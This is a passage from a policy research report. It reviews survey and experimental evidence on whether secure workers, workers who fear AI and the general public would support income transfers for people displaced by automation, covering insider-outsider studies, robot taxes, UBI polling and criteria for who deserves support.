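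Häusermann and Schwander (2013) proposed a scale of "outsiderness" based on risk. The scale can also sort people into two groups, but it allows one insider to be much less secure than another. Natili and Negri note that measures of this kind predict a person's risk from occupation, skill, age and gender. A young woman with a permanent job in a risky occupation may therefore be more of an outsider than an older man with a temporary contract in a safe occupation.

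Findings depend on how outsiders are defined. *Who are the Outsiders and What Do They Want?* defines them by social class, allowing for differences between countries, and finds that this explains attitudes to the welfare state better than labour market status does. *The Political Consequences of Labor Market Dualization* (Vlandas, 2019) finds that status matters more than occupational risk. *Outsiders at the ballot box* (2017) compares four definitions and warns that researchers who use different ones may be talking past each other.

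Vlandas analysed both kinds of risk together, using surveys from 17 countries in 1985, 1990, 1996 and 2006. Both increased support for policies for outsiders. Unemployed people were especially likely to want the government to spend more on the unemployed and guarantee them a decent standard of living. High unemployment in a person's occupation did most to increase support for making the government responsible for providing a job for everyone who wants one.

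These surveys didn't record whether an employee's contract was temporary or permanent, so Vlandas's finding on status is mainly about being unemployed. Part-time workers had much the same views as other employees. In a 2008 survey that did record contract type, temporary workers leaned the same way as unemployed people, but less strongly.

During partial automation, these measures would therefore classify some people differently. Someone already replaced by software is an outsider by any of them. An accountant with a permanent contract whose former colleagues can't find work is an insider by contract but close to an outsider by occupation. In Vlandas's data, employed people in high-unemployment occupations wanted more spending on the unemployed, so the accountant may well support transfers, but might support government provision of jobs even more strongly.

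### Job protection and benefits in France

If Rueda's theory is right, temporary workers should want weaker protection for permanent staff. Guillaud and Marx could test this directly because French politicians had proposed to replace temporary and permanent contracts with a single contract. Under the proposal, firms could dismiss people more easily than under a permanent contract, but severance pay would rise with length of service. About 10% of French workers had a fixed-term contract at the time, but more than 70% of new hires did.

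The survey covered 2,014 registered voters after the 2012 presidential election. It also included a question about spending on unemployment insurance and training for the unemployed. The table gives the raw answers and the number of people in the larger groups.

| Employment status | Against the single contract | Want more spending on the unemployed | Want less spending on the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
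| Permanent full-time (462) | 65% | 45% | 21% |
| Fixed-term (99) | 67% | 59% | 11% |
| Unemployed (142) | 55% | 66% | 10% |
| Civil servant (183) | 69% | 52% | 13% |
| Self-employed (78) | 46% | 39% | 33% |

Temporary workers opposed the reform as often as permanent ones did, perhaps because many of them expected to get a permanent job soon and wanted it to be secure. Unemployed people were significantly more open to the change, though most of them also opposed it. Views on job protection therefore differed between people with and without work, and temporary workers agreed with insiders.

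On spending, temporary workers were much closer to unemployed people. Support was about 15 points higher among temporary workers than among permanent full-timers, and about 22 points higher among unemployed people. Both differences remained after Guillaud and Marx accounted for income, ideology and occupation, though the evidence on temporary workers became weaker. People with low incomes were also more supportive than people with high incomes, and this gap was about as large as the one between unemployed people and permanent full-timers.

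This is the clearest sign of self-interest in the French data, and it at least partly concerns transfers. But more than twice as many permanent full-timers wanted to raise spending as wanted to cut it. French civil servants, who are very hard to dismiss, were somewhat more generous than permanent employees elsewhere in the raw figures, and no less generous after adjusting for other differences. If job security made people less generous, civil servants should have been the least generous group.

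Guillaud and Marx also found that support for job protection among permanent workers was about 11 points higher in the occupations with the most unemployment than in those with the least, but their sample was too small to establish this firmly. The difference suggests that automation could increase insiders' support for job protection, because workers in a shrinking occupation may keep their jobs mainly because they are hard to dismiss.

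### Couples with one secure partner

Couples with one insider and one outsider could make the conflict between the two groups less sharp. In Vlandas's data, people whose spouse worked full-time were less supportive of higher unemployment benefits, and people with an unemployed spouse were more likely to think the state should look after the unemployed.

Häusermann, Kurer and Schwander (2016) found in *Sharing the Risk?* that a woman's attitude to social policy depended on her partner's position in the labour market, but a man's did not. Among outsiders who lived with insiders, then, only the women adopted their partners' views. Only a small minority of people in Western Europe were outsiders whose household gave them a safety net.

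The result also gives less reason to hope that family ties will lead insiders to support transfers during partial automation. If the pattern persists, a secure woman may come to support transfers when her husband loses his job to software, but a secure man may not when his wife loses hers. The difference may have to do with men's higher earnings, since a couple loses less income when the lower earner is laid off. Automation could change this if it mostly displaced the higher earner.

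### Fifteen countries in 2025

The best recent evidence comes from the survey of 15 European countries that Poltier and Pontusson analysed. Between 1,500 and 3,000 people in each country said whether certain promises would make them more or less likely to vote for a party. One promise was to give people in part-time and temporary jobs full access to unemployment benefit, sick pay and compensation for injuries at work.

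Among permanent full-time employees, the share who became more likely to vote for the party exceeded the share who became less likely by 37 percentage points, the lowest net support of any group. Permanent part-timers had the highest, at +54. They lose their jobs less often than full-timers do, so fear of unemployment can't fully explain the support. The promise was partly for part-timers, so they may have been thinking of their own benefits.

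Net support was positive in every country among insiders, defined as permanent full-timers and unemployed people who had recently held only permanent jobs. It ranged from +18 in the Netherlands to +57 in Greece. Outsiders were more supportive than insiders in every country except Greece. Poltier and Pontusson conclude that opposition from insiders can hardly explain why governments have done so little to improve outsiders' access to benefits.

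The gaps between groups look small compared with the disputes that Rueda's theory describes. After accounting for age, income, political views and other characteristics, fixed-term workers were 8 points more likely than permanent full-timers to say the promise would attract their vote. For people in more precarious work, such as platform workers and employees with only a few hours a week, the gap was 5 points, about the same as the gap between women and men.

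There were still signs of self-interest. Permanent full-timers were more supportive if many people in their occupation had insecure jobs, and people in all groups were more supportive if they thought they had worse access to benefits than other workers. Having recently been an outsider seemed to matter less. About 8% of permanent full-timers had spent part of the previous year in insecure work or a long spell of unemployment, and they were not significantly more supportive than those who had been secure throughout. This group was small, so there could still be a modest difference.

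Insiders also tended to be less supportive in countries with generous unemployment insurance. The correlation was −0.45 across the 15 countries, and −0.54 without Italy, an outlier. Poltier and Pontusson suggest that insiders who can count on good benefits worry less about falling into insecure work, and that opening a generous scheme to more people costs taxpayers more. This might be a problem for graduates whom firms never hired, since the scheme now excludes them. Insiders might defend a high benefit for people who had paid into it but be reluctant to extend it.

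Premise 2 seems to imply that insiders should be less generous where there are more outsiders. Poltier and Pontusson found no meaningful correlation between a country's share of insecure jobs and net support among its permanent full-time workers. This is weak evidence against the premise, because the sample was only 15 countries and insiders' fear of ending up in an insecure job may have offset the higher cost of the reform.

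### From temporary workers to displaced people

The 2025 question was about people who work, and they cost much less to support than displaced people. In the invented country from the start of the report, where the monthly benefit was $1,600, a temporary worker who is unemployed for two months a year draws $3,200 and pays taxes for the other ten months. A displaced person draws $19,200 every year and pays no tax on wages. Insiders' willing support for the temporary worker therefore doesn't show that they would also support the displaced person.

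The respondents were also not told who would pay. Poltier and Pontusson acknowledge this and think it very plausible that insiders would be much less supportive if the reform raised their own contributions or lowered their own benefits. Net support among permanent full-timers would fall from +37 to zero if about 19 in every 100 switched from "more likely" to "less likely".

The 1996 survey shows that a shift of this size is possible. In every group, support for paying more tax to create jobs was at least 18 percentage points lower than support for guaranteeing young people training or work. The two questions differed in more than the mention of tax, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Even when the question mentioned tax, at least 40% of insiders said they would pay.

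Respondents to the 2025 survey also gave their views on more generous social assistance, which doesn't usually require a work record, and on UBI. These policies are closer to the transfers that displaced people would need. After accounting for other characteristics, fixed-term workers were 4 to 5 points more likely than permanent full-timers to favour a party that promised either. These gaps are about half as large as the one on access to insurance. The authors left both questions out of their main analysis, partly because they doubted that respondents knew what a UBI was. The survey did not explain the term.

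Insiders in occupations with many insecure jobs were more supportive of access to unemployment insurance, but not clearly more supportive of social assistance or UBI once Poltier and Pontusson accounted for income, politics and other characteristics. These insiders may want insurance in case they end up in an insecure job, without expecting ever to need long-term support. If insecure workers think about automation in the same way, fear might lead them to defend unemployment insurance but do little for displaced people who have used up their entitlement or never had one.

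Unemployed people are a closer comparison for displaced people than temporary workers are, and they differ more from insiders. In France, the gap with insiders on spending was 22 points for unemployed people and 15 for temporary workers. Vlandas also found that being unemployed had a stronger effect than having a temporary contract. But most unemployed people in these surveys could expect to work again, and insiders could imagine being unemployed themselves for a few months. Insiders were not asked in any of the surveys to pay for a large group that would never return to work.

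So premise 3 is right that job security makes people less supportive of transfers, but today's insiders are much less hostile to them than the pessimistic argument requires. For that argument to hold, insiders would have to become much less generous under partial automation, either because transfers cost more or because they saw displaced people differently from today's outsiders.

Broad support for a reform may also achieve little if the reform costs money. Since the early 2010s, governments that wanted to help outsiders have mostly limited how long firms can keep people on fixed-term contracts. Voters prefer better access to benefits, but limiting contracts is less expensive for the state, which Poltier and Pontusson think may explain the choice. During partial automation, governments could take a similarly cheap step by making it harder for firms to replace existing staff with software.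 Insiders would keep their jobs longer, but people already out of work would get no money, and firms might become even more reluctant to hire.

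## What workers who feel threatened by AI ask for

In the models, workers' fear for their own jobs was the main thing that could stop benefits from falling as displacement spread. This fear helps displaced people only if many workers feel it and it makes them want transfers. Workers might instead want rules that make it harder for firms to replace them.

### Fear of automation before ChatGPT

Researchers studied this question well before generative AI, when the threat came from robots and office software. Thewissen and Rueda found that Europeans in routine jobs wanted slightly more redistribution. Almost 65,000 people had answered, on a five-point scale, whether the government should reduce differences in income. An increase in routine work about as large as that between a building worker's job and a machine operator's was associated with 0.05 points more support. An increase in income from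 half the average to one and a half times the average was associated with about 0.2 points less support. The association between routine work and support was more than twice as strong among people on 175% of the average income as among people on half of it, as Thewissen and Rueda had predicted.

*Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation* (Kurer and Häusermann, 2022) examines support for specific policies, which a question about income differences doesn't measure. It uses a survey of eight Western European countries from late 2018, in which employed people estimated the chance that a machine or software would take over their job within ten years. Those who gave higher estimates were more likely to want higher unemployment benefits, but no more likely to want spending on education or on services that help the long-term unemployed back to work.

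That pattern held when people had to accept lower pensions in return for higher unemployment benefits. Kurer and Häusermann had thought that well-educated workers might prefer training, but if anything, fear increased support for benefits more among them than among less educated workers. The effect was about as large as that of age and smaller than that of income.

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*. Most people they surveyed thought new technology at work had good consequences, and few wanted to slow it down. Workers who worried about technology were more likely to want it slowed, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

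Worried workers may also differ from others in ways that surveys miss, so some researchers have tried to change how people see the threat. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) describes three experiments in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang made people more aware of automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, nor did it reduce their opposition to globalisation. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

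A later experiment did find that fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution, according to Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023). This fear also led them to plan to join a union to protect their jobs, but not to learn new skills or change occupation. The two results may differ because workers can know that machines threaten jobs in general without fearing for their own.

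Many workers also seem to have had little idea how likely their jobs were to be automated. In *They're Coming for You!*, Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson compared how Americans saw this risk to their own jobs in 2019 with expert ratings of the same occupations. The ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Workers who thought a machine would replace them supported a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, more than other workers did, but mainly if they were Republicans. Democrats tended to support it whatever they thought about their jobs. The respondents did small paid tasks online, so they may not be typical of American workers.

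### How many workers feel threatened

In 2018 few workers felt threatened. The median employee in Kurer and Häusermann's survey put their chance of losing their job to a machine within ten years at 10%, and the mean was 23%. In most of the eight countries surveyed, between 10% and 20% of employees put the chance at 50% or more, and fewer than 5% put it above 90%. Machine assemblers and customer service clerks were the most worried. People with more education or higher incomes were generally less worried.

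By 2024 fear was more widespread and no longer depended on education. That year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, questioned more than 27,000 people in 27 countries for its Risks that Matter survey. At every level of education, about 35% thought an AI tool such as ChatGPT was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The share was above half in Turkey and South Korea and about 20% in Estonia and Austria.

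The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how much fear grew. Someone who saw a 30% chance of losing their job would probably have called that loss unlikely in 2024, so the 35% is best compared with the 10% to 20% who saw at least an even chance in 2018. The 2018 survey also asked about the next ten years instead of five.

Most people in 2024 didn't expect AI to take their own job soon, but they were much more pessimistic about other people's jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs.

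This supports premise 1, which requires a large group of workers to believe that displacement happens to other people. If the small model is right, a public in which most people expect many job losses but few expect to lose their own job would be unlikely to support generous transfers.

A worker can feel safe for the next five years without feeling safe for life. Suppose someone aged 35 thinks there is a 3% chance each year that AI will take their job. The chance that this happens within five years is about 14%, so they would truthfully call it unlikely, but it rises to about 60% over thirty years. Surveys that cover only the next few years may therefore count many people as secure even though they have good reason to want insurance.

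Graduates are now as worried as people who left school early, so the insecure and the poor are less often the same people. This should broaden the coalition for transfers, provided that worried graduates want them.

### What threatened workers supported in 2024

The OECD survey also covered four ways governments might respond to technological change. One was a robot tax, a tax on replacing workers with machines or software. The table compares people who thought AI was likely to take their job with people who didn't, after adjusting for education, household income, contract security, sex and age.

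| Policy | Support among people who feel threatened | Support among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| UBI | about 55% | about 50% |
| More retraining for adults | about 53% | over 60% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | about half | about half, but slightly fewer |

Feeling threatened by AI raises workers' support most for a robot tax, much less for UBI, and hardly at all for unemployment benefits. Workers who feel threatened are less keen on retraining than others, at every age and level of education. Of these four policies, only a robot tax could stop a firm from replacing someone.

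If 35% of people feel threatened, overall support is about 52% for both a robot tax and UBI. If everyone came to feel threatened and answered as threatened people do now, support would rise to 60% for a robot tax but only to 55% for UBI. More widespread fear would therefore add little to support for transfers, unless people who see mass displacement around them react much more strongly than people who expected it in 2024.

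But the figures also count against the pessimistic argument, because about half of the people who feel safe support UBI and about half want higher unemployment benefits. In the small model, support for transfers depends almost entirely on the voter's own risk, whereas in the survey it depends much more on what people think the state should do. People who thought the government should do more for people's economic security had odds of supporting higher unemployment benefits about 2.5 times as high as those who didn't. Richer people were less supportive of UBI and unemployment benefits, but about as supportive of a robot tax as everyone else.

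Retraining probably appeals less to threatened people because its benefits come late, if at all. A translator who expects software to take over translation may doubt that a course in bookkeeping will lead to a job that lasts. Support for retraining was also higher among older people than among the youngest adults, although older people have less time to use new skills. This suggests that many people favour retraining for others.

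Where governments already spend a lot on social protection, people who fear AI are less likely to want higher unemployment benefits or a UBI, much like the insiders in Poltier and Pontusson's survey. This doesn't mean that they want existing benefits cut. Their support for a robot tax is equally high whatever their country spends, perhaps because no benefit system protects them as well as keeping their job.

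These results are less favourable to benefits than Kurer and Häusermann's from 2018. One possible reason is that the earlier survey offered no robot tax or UBI, so worried people who wanted something new could only ask for more of the policies they already knew. Another is that unemployment benefits are designed for people who will soon find another job, while someone who expects AI to take their occupation may doubt that they can.

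### Why exposure can reduce support for transfers

Workers are exposed to AI if it can do many of the tasks in their occupation, whether or not they fear it. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2025) used surveys and an experiment in Western Europe and found that people in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution. That seems to contradict the OECD survey, in which people who feared AI were somewhat more supportive of UBI and unemployment benefits.

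Lall's explanation is that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. For example, a lawyer who earns 100 might be able to draft contracts twice as fast with AI. If cheaper contracts bring in many more clients, the firm may keep all its lawyers and pay them 120. If demand for contracts doesn't grow, the firm needs only half as many lawyers. A lawyer who sees a 90% chance of the higher salary and a 10% chance of losing the job and living on a benefit of 40 expects an average income of 112. This lawyer expects to gain from AI and to have more income for the state to tax.

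The lawyer would count as highly exposed in Lall's study but not as threatened under the OECD's definition, because a 10% chance does not count as likely. A colleague who expected demand to stay flat would be equally exposed and very afraid. The two studies therefore classify the same people differently, and both can be right. Exposure goes with lower support for redistribution as long as most exposed workers expect to gain.

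Some of the optimistic lawyers will be wrong during partial automation. Those who lost their jobs would presumably come to want transfers, but those who kept them would be earning more than before and would have seen their optimism confirmed. If Lall's result applied to this second group, they would fit the pessimistic argument about secure workers, because they would be better able to pay for transfers but less willing to. The finding is therefore more a warning about workers who do well under automation than about those who fear it now.

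Using AI doesn't necessarily have the same effect as working in an occupation exposed to it. In the experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who got help from generative AI did not feel more at risk afterwards. They viewed the technology more favorably and were less inclined to limit its use, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Self-interest can't easily explain that added support. They may have concluded that AI would be good for them but hard on other people.

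### Experiments on the threat from AI

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in late 2024. Some first read a statement by an imaginary politician about automation and AI. The politician promised growth and new jobs in one version, predicted job losses and worse working conditions in another, and did both in a third. A control group read no statement.

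In the control group, 66% thought AI would reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the mixed one by 4 points. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. People who read the pessimistic statement were also more likely to choose a robot tax than those who read the optimistic one.

All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, and by similar amounts, even though one described AI creating jobs and another described it destroying them. Merely thinking about AI may have been enough to raise support. The redistribution category also mixed UBI and unemployment benefits with minimum wages and lower taxes on labour, which do little for someone without work.

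An experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues cite, comes closer to the threat an insider would feel. Workers watched a video of a language model doing the most common core task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The OECD survey found the same pattern, but a difference in temperament between anxious and confident people can't explain the experiment's result.

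Arntz and colleagues gave a random group of respondents scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The findings made people less worried, but the effect on which policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs. The same bad news about AI could therefore increase support for transfers among some workers and reduce it among others.

People can express such opinions without acting on them. In Battiston and colleagues' study, about 43% of all respondents said they would sign a public petition on automation and AI, but only about 3% did so when they got the link. Of those who signed, 52% chose a petition that combined support for the technology with protection for workers, 36% chose the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

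Most people who want AI restricted seem more concerned about jobs than about the technology. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey that presented 24,493 people with different accounts of what AI might do to a workplace. The respondents came from 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and much of northern Europe. They most wanted strict rules when workers lost their jobs to AI and firms made no extra profit from it, and wanted them much less when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents preferred stricter rules than right-wing respondents did, but AI's effect on jobs influenced both groups.

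That leaves some room for optimism about transfers, since people who judge AI by its consequences might accept automation if the gains were shared widely enough. But the result is about new jobs, and giving money to people who lost their jobs may reassure voters less than new jobs would.

### Where UBI stands in American polls

American polls have compared many more policies, though mostly among the general public rather than threatened workers. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), an advocacy group, polled 56,000 people on 79 economic policies (*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, 2026). Respondents read a short argument for each policy and one against it, then had to choose a side. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 policies, and support exceeded opposition by at least 40 points for each of the twelve most popular.

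Policies on jobs and training had significantly more public support than those on taxes, income support, or the ownership and governance of AI. CSAIP still reports strong support for some transfers, such as compensating workers affected by automation and strengthening the existing safety net. But it also says that some of the policies large enough to match the problem would struggle to win public support.

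CSAIP is not neutral. Its founders include the pollster David Shor and several people from Democratic politics, and its partner is the polling firm Blue Rose Research. According to *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, the founders hope to find popular ideas that they and their allies can lobby Congress to adopt. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as an exercise in finding messages that help Democrats. CSAIP also chose which policies to test, so the 61 out of 79 partly reflects its choices. The ranking of the groups is harder to dismiss, since an organisation set up to share the gains from AI had no obvious reason to want income support to do worse than job programmes.

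Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, provides the clearest comparison involving UBI. It asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund different programmes. Support for the tax was 74% if the money went to training displaced workers, 74% for creating jobs, 70% for unemployment insurance and 59% for UBI. AI companies would pay in every case, so the differences must reflect how voters want the money used.

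Describing a universal payment as a dividend can make it more popular than other policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,000 adults could select any of seven responses to AI. The most popular, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay all Americans a dividend. Only 8.7% wanted governments to do nothing. Such a dividend is effectively a UBI, though perhaps a small one. It may appeal to people because it sounds like a share of something they partly own, while a basic income sounds like a substitute for earning a living.

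Americans seem to dislike replacing jobs with cash payments, even in theory. Blue Rose asked 12,000 of them to imagine a world in which machines do almost all paid work. More wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to provide a UBI, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Most thought jobs provide dignity and purpose. Consistent Democratic voters leaned more towards UBI, and middle-aged people were more evenly divided than the young and the old. But respondents also wanted the public to share in the profits of AI companies, so they weren't opposed to receiving money they hadn't worked for.

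A 2026 poll by the Milken Institute and Harris had similar results. Workers wanted help to get through the transition, "not a check to sit it out", as Fortune (2026) puts it. They supported free training, advance notice of layoffs and wage insurance. Wage insurance is itself a transfer, but it usually replaces part of the pay someone loses when they have to take a worse-paid job, so it would not help a person who can't find any job.

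### How large a transfer would replace a job

Someone may prefer a job to a UBI because they are attached to the work or because they doubt that the UBI would be large enough. Jacobs (2026) tried to separate these reasons in *What is Work For?*, a Google DeepMind-supported study of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers said how much guaranteed income, as a share of their current pay, would persuade them to leave their jobs.

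Most workers would leave their jobs if they still received their full salary. One in five would stay even if offered 120% of it not to work, and this share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. The median demand was 70% of salary among workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay, and 80% among the third of all workers who valued the work for its own sake.

So most workers would accept a large enough transfer, but it would have to be much larger than most proposals they have probably heard of. In the invented country from the start of the report, displaced people began with benefits worth 40% of a worker's after-tax income. A worker who wants 70% or 80% has good reason to defend the job instead, even if the work means nothing to them. Later voters can also cut a benefit, whereas the income in Jacobs's question was guaranteed.

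Workers who thought AI more likely to automate their jobs asked for smaller payments to give them up, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs warns that the data can't show which way the influence runs, because pessimistic people might both expect automation and ask for less. But someone who expects to lose their job anyway might also reasonably accept less to give it up. If so, workers may become more willing to live on transfers as they lose hope of keeping their jobs.

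For now, workers at risk seem to want job protection more than transfers, though many want both. The evidence is strongest for a robot tax and other limits on automation, support for which increases with fear in the OECD survey and responds to the threat of automation in experiments. The evidence that fear increases demand for transfers is older or weaker. Workers therefore do have an insurance motive, but they seek much of that insurance through job protection, so it would be unwise to rely on this motive to maintain benefits as displacement spreads.

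A robot tax could divide threatened workers from people who have already lost their jobs. A tax high enough to stop firms from automating would protect the people still employed but raise little money, because few firms would pay it. A lower tax would let more automation go ahead and so raise more money for displaced people.

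## Who is thought to deserve support, and how that changes as unemployment rises

Job security makes workers less willing to pay for transfers, and workers who fear AI often want job protection more than benefits. Displaced people may therefore depend on the sympathy of voters who never expect to need transfers. In the OECD survey, about half of the people who felt safe from AI wanted higher unemployment benefits. But they answered when few people were displaced, and those benefits would cost much more under partial automation.

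The small model gives a rough idea of how much sympathy voters would need to support the same relative benefit as unemployment rises. Its altruistic voter, who puts 10% of the weight on the average welfare of all adults, wants a relative benefit of about 52% when 10% of adults are out of work. With 30% out of work, the voter would have to put more than half of the weight on average welfare to want the same relative benefit, which is a lot to expect of people who feel safe.

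Sympathy might also be a belief about how much each person without work should get, however many there are. If wages are 100 and a voter thinks every displaced person should get 45, the voter would accept a tax of 5% of wages when 10% of adults are out of work and about 19% when 30% are. This kind of sympathy could sustain transfers for a long time, provided the voter still thinks displaced people deserve the money.

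### The five criteria

The sociologist Wim van Oorschot (2000) studied who people think deserves support in *Who Should Get What, and Why?*, using a 1995 survey that asked Dutch people about the right of 29 groups to financial support. Later researchers have mostly used the same five criteria, which Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*. People seem more deserving if they had little control over what happened to them, if they are in greater need, if they belong to the same group as the person judging (identity), if they are grateful and follow the rules (attitude), and if they have contributed to society or are likely to (reciprocity).

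The table applies the criteria to three people whom automation might leave without work. The entries are guesses at how a typical worker with a secure job would see each person.

| Criterion | Programmer laid off at 50 | Graduate never hired | Person who has been out of work for ten years and has stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Strong claim, since software replaced the whole team | Fairly strong, though some will blame the choice of degree | Weak, since giving up looks like a choice |
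| Need | Doubtful, because of savings and past salary | Doubtful if the parents can help | Strong |
| Identity | Strong among office workers | Strong among parents of young adults | Weak, after years away from colleagues |
| Attitude | Good while applying for jobs | Good while applying for jobs | Poor |
| Reciprocity | Strong, after decades of paying tax | Weak, with only a promise of future work | Fading |

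The programmer does best overall, but both the programmer and the graduate could do badly on need. In October 2024 Diessner and colleagues asked 3,916 Americans to compare pairs of workers who had recently lost their jobs and choose which of the two should get more income assistance from the government. The workers varied in age, gender, education and parents' social class, but all had worked full-time for about $60,000 a year. A college degree lowered a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, so when only one of the two had a degree, respondents chose the graduate about 40% of the time.

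Respondents were less willing to support people with degrees, apparently because they expected graduates to find another job easily. This penalty for having a degree was more than twice as large among respondents who strongly believed this as among the others. It also grew by 2.6 points when respondents read beforehand that computers, email and smartphones had mostly benefited educated workers. Even respondents with degrees preferred to help people without them.

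If AI made it obvious that graduates couldn't find work, this penalty might shrink or disappear. Diessner and colleagues raise this possibility but expect beliefs about who gains from technology to change slowly. By the start of 2026, people with a four-year degree already made up a record share of unemployed Americans, at nearly 37%. For a time, many graduates could have no prospects while most voters still assume that they'll be fine.

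The graduate in the table has further disadvantages. Respondents were less willing to help younger workers, and having upper-class parents instead of lower-class ones reduced a worker's chance of being chosen by about 40 points. So a young graduate from a comfortable family would probably get little sympathy, even with no income. The experiment didn't test this directly, because every worker in it had held a job.

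People who have stopped looking for work have the greatest need but do badly on almost every other criterion for deserving support. An opinion column in the Washington Examiner, *Americans still believe in work. The AI crowd hasn't gotten the memo*, cites polls showing that Americans overwhelmingly want adults who can work to do so, or at least look for work, in return for welfare. The column opposes unconditional payments as a response to AI, but the principle it defends is widespread. During partial automation, however, looking for work may be futile for some people. If benefits still depended on it, they would have to send out applications that had no chance of success just to show they were willing to work.

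Willingness to work doesn't always make people seem equally deserving. In experiments within a large American election survey in 2022, Bae found that people thought gig workers less deserving than traditional employees, despite the gig workers' motivation to work. The difference was larger for immigrants. Displaced workers who earn a small income from odd jobs might therefore get less sympathy than they expect.

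Race could make some voters more willing to support people displaced by AI. Diessner and colleagues cite American research showing that white people's hostility to welfare depends heavily on a belief that Black people are lazy. If many of the displaced are white office workers, voters who hold this prejudice will find it harder to see recipients as unlike themselves. They might still support a generous scheme only for redundant professionals, and not for existing claimants.

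### Whether it matters that a machine took the job

Workers displaced by automation should do well on the first criterion, since it is hard to blame a worker for being slower than software. Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, tested this on a nationally representative sample of Americans. They described a worker who had lost a job to technology, to a foreign worker or to another American. Respondents thought the worker was more at fault when the job went to another American than in the other two cases, perhaps because this suggests that the other person was better at it. Respondents who blamed the worker less tended to support unemployment benefits more.

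Losing a job to a machine therefore reduces blame about as much as losing it to a foreign competitor. Automation also seems to add little to existing support for transfers. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, had 5,685 Americans read a news story about a garment factory. In the control version, the factory announced its plans for the year and nobody lost a job. In the others, it was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, because of new technology, falling demand, bad management, or a move of production to France or Cambodia. Respondents then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the workers financial assistance such as unemployment compensation or training, or restrict imports.

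In the control group, 68% chose financial assistance. The technology story raised this share by about 3 points, too little to be sure of a real effect. The story about bad management raised it by about 6 points, the only clear increase, perhaps because people wanted to help the workers without protecting the managers from competition. The story about moving production to Cambodia lowered it by about 7 points.

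Stories about foreign causes instead increased support for import restrictions. About 10% of the control group chose them, compared with 16% of those who read about technology, 25% of those who read about France and 31% of those who read about Cambodia. The France and Cambodia stories differed only in the name of the country.

Since respondents could choose only one option, some who picked import restrictions may also have wanted to help the workers. *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, a working paper by Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), avoids this problem. Its 3,154 American respondents read about layoffs at a car plant and rated three policies separately from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs, and limits on replacing workers with automation. In different versions of the story, the jobs had gone to American machines, foreign machines, other American workers or foreign workers.

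Losing jobs to foreign workers provoked the strongest reaction, raising the three ratings combined by about 10 points compared with losing them to workers in another American state. Automation had no clear effect on the total. Unemployment benefits made up about 39% of the total when American technology had replaced the workers and 36% when the jobs had gone abroad. But the total was higher in the second case, so the rating for benefits was probably about 70 in both. People who blamed foreigners seem to have wanted more protection on top of roughly the same benefits.

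Respondents also put more weight on limiting automation, and less on benefits, when the technology came from European or Asian firms than when it came from American ones. Chaudoin and Mangini attribute this to economic nationalism, arguing that Americans hesitate to restrict an industry in which their country leads. They predict that people in countries without such an industry would be more willing to restrict automation. This could matter a lot for AI, because most countries buy their best models from American or Chinese companies. A French translator who loses work to an American model loses it to both a machine and a foreign firm, so French voters may react to such losses more as Americans react to offshoring.

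In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) notes that Americans like technology even though they worry that it will take jobs. In Wu's experiment, people responded to the technological threat by supporting restrictions on outgroups, such as foreigners, in the hope of improving wages and job prospects at home. Such restrictions might protect some workers but would not provide an income to anyone who had lost a job to software.

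Few experiments compare AI with other causes of job loss. In a study described by Northeastern University, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios about either AI or offshoring and asked them to judge possible responses. Retraining was far more popular than the alternatives and had support across parties. It suits voters who think displaced people deserve help but should work again.

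An earlier experiment by Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that reading a story about automation didn't make Americans want more government intervention. Ladreit attributes this partly to people's views of fairness and partly to how vulnerable they felt. Together, these experiments suggest that voters place little blame on people displaced by machines, but that this doesn't make them much more generous. The cause of job loss also has a small effect compared with party. In Di Tella and Rodrik's control group, 78% of people who supported or leaned towards Hillary Clinton chose financial assistance, compared with 52% of those who supported or leaned towards Donald Trump.

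### Opinion in past downturns

People in these experiments read about strangers for a few minutes, whereas people in a recession see job losses around them for months or years and may lose their own jobs.

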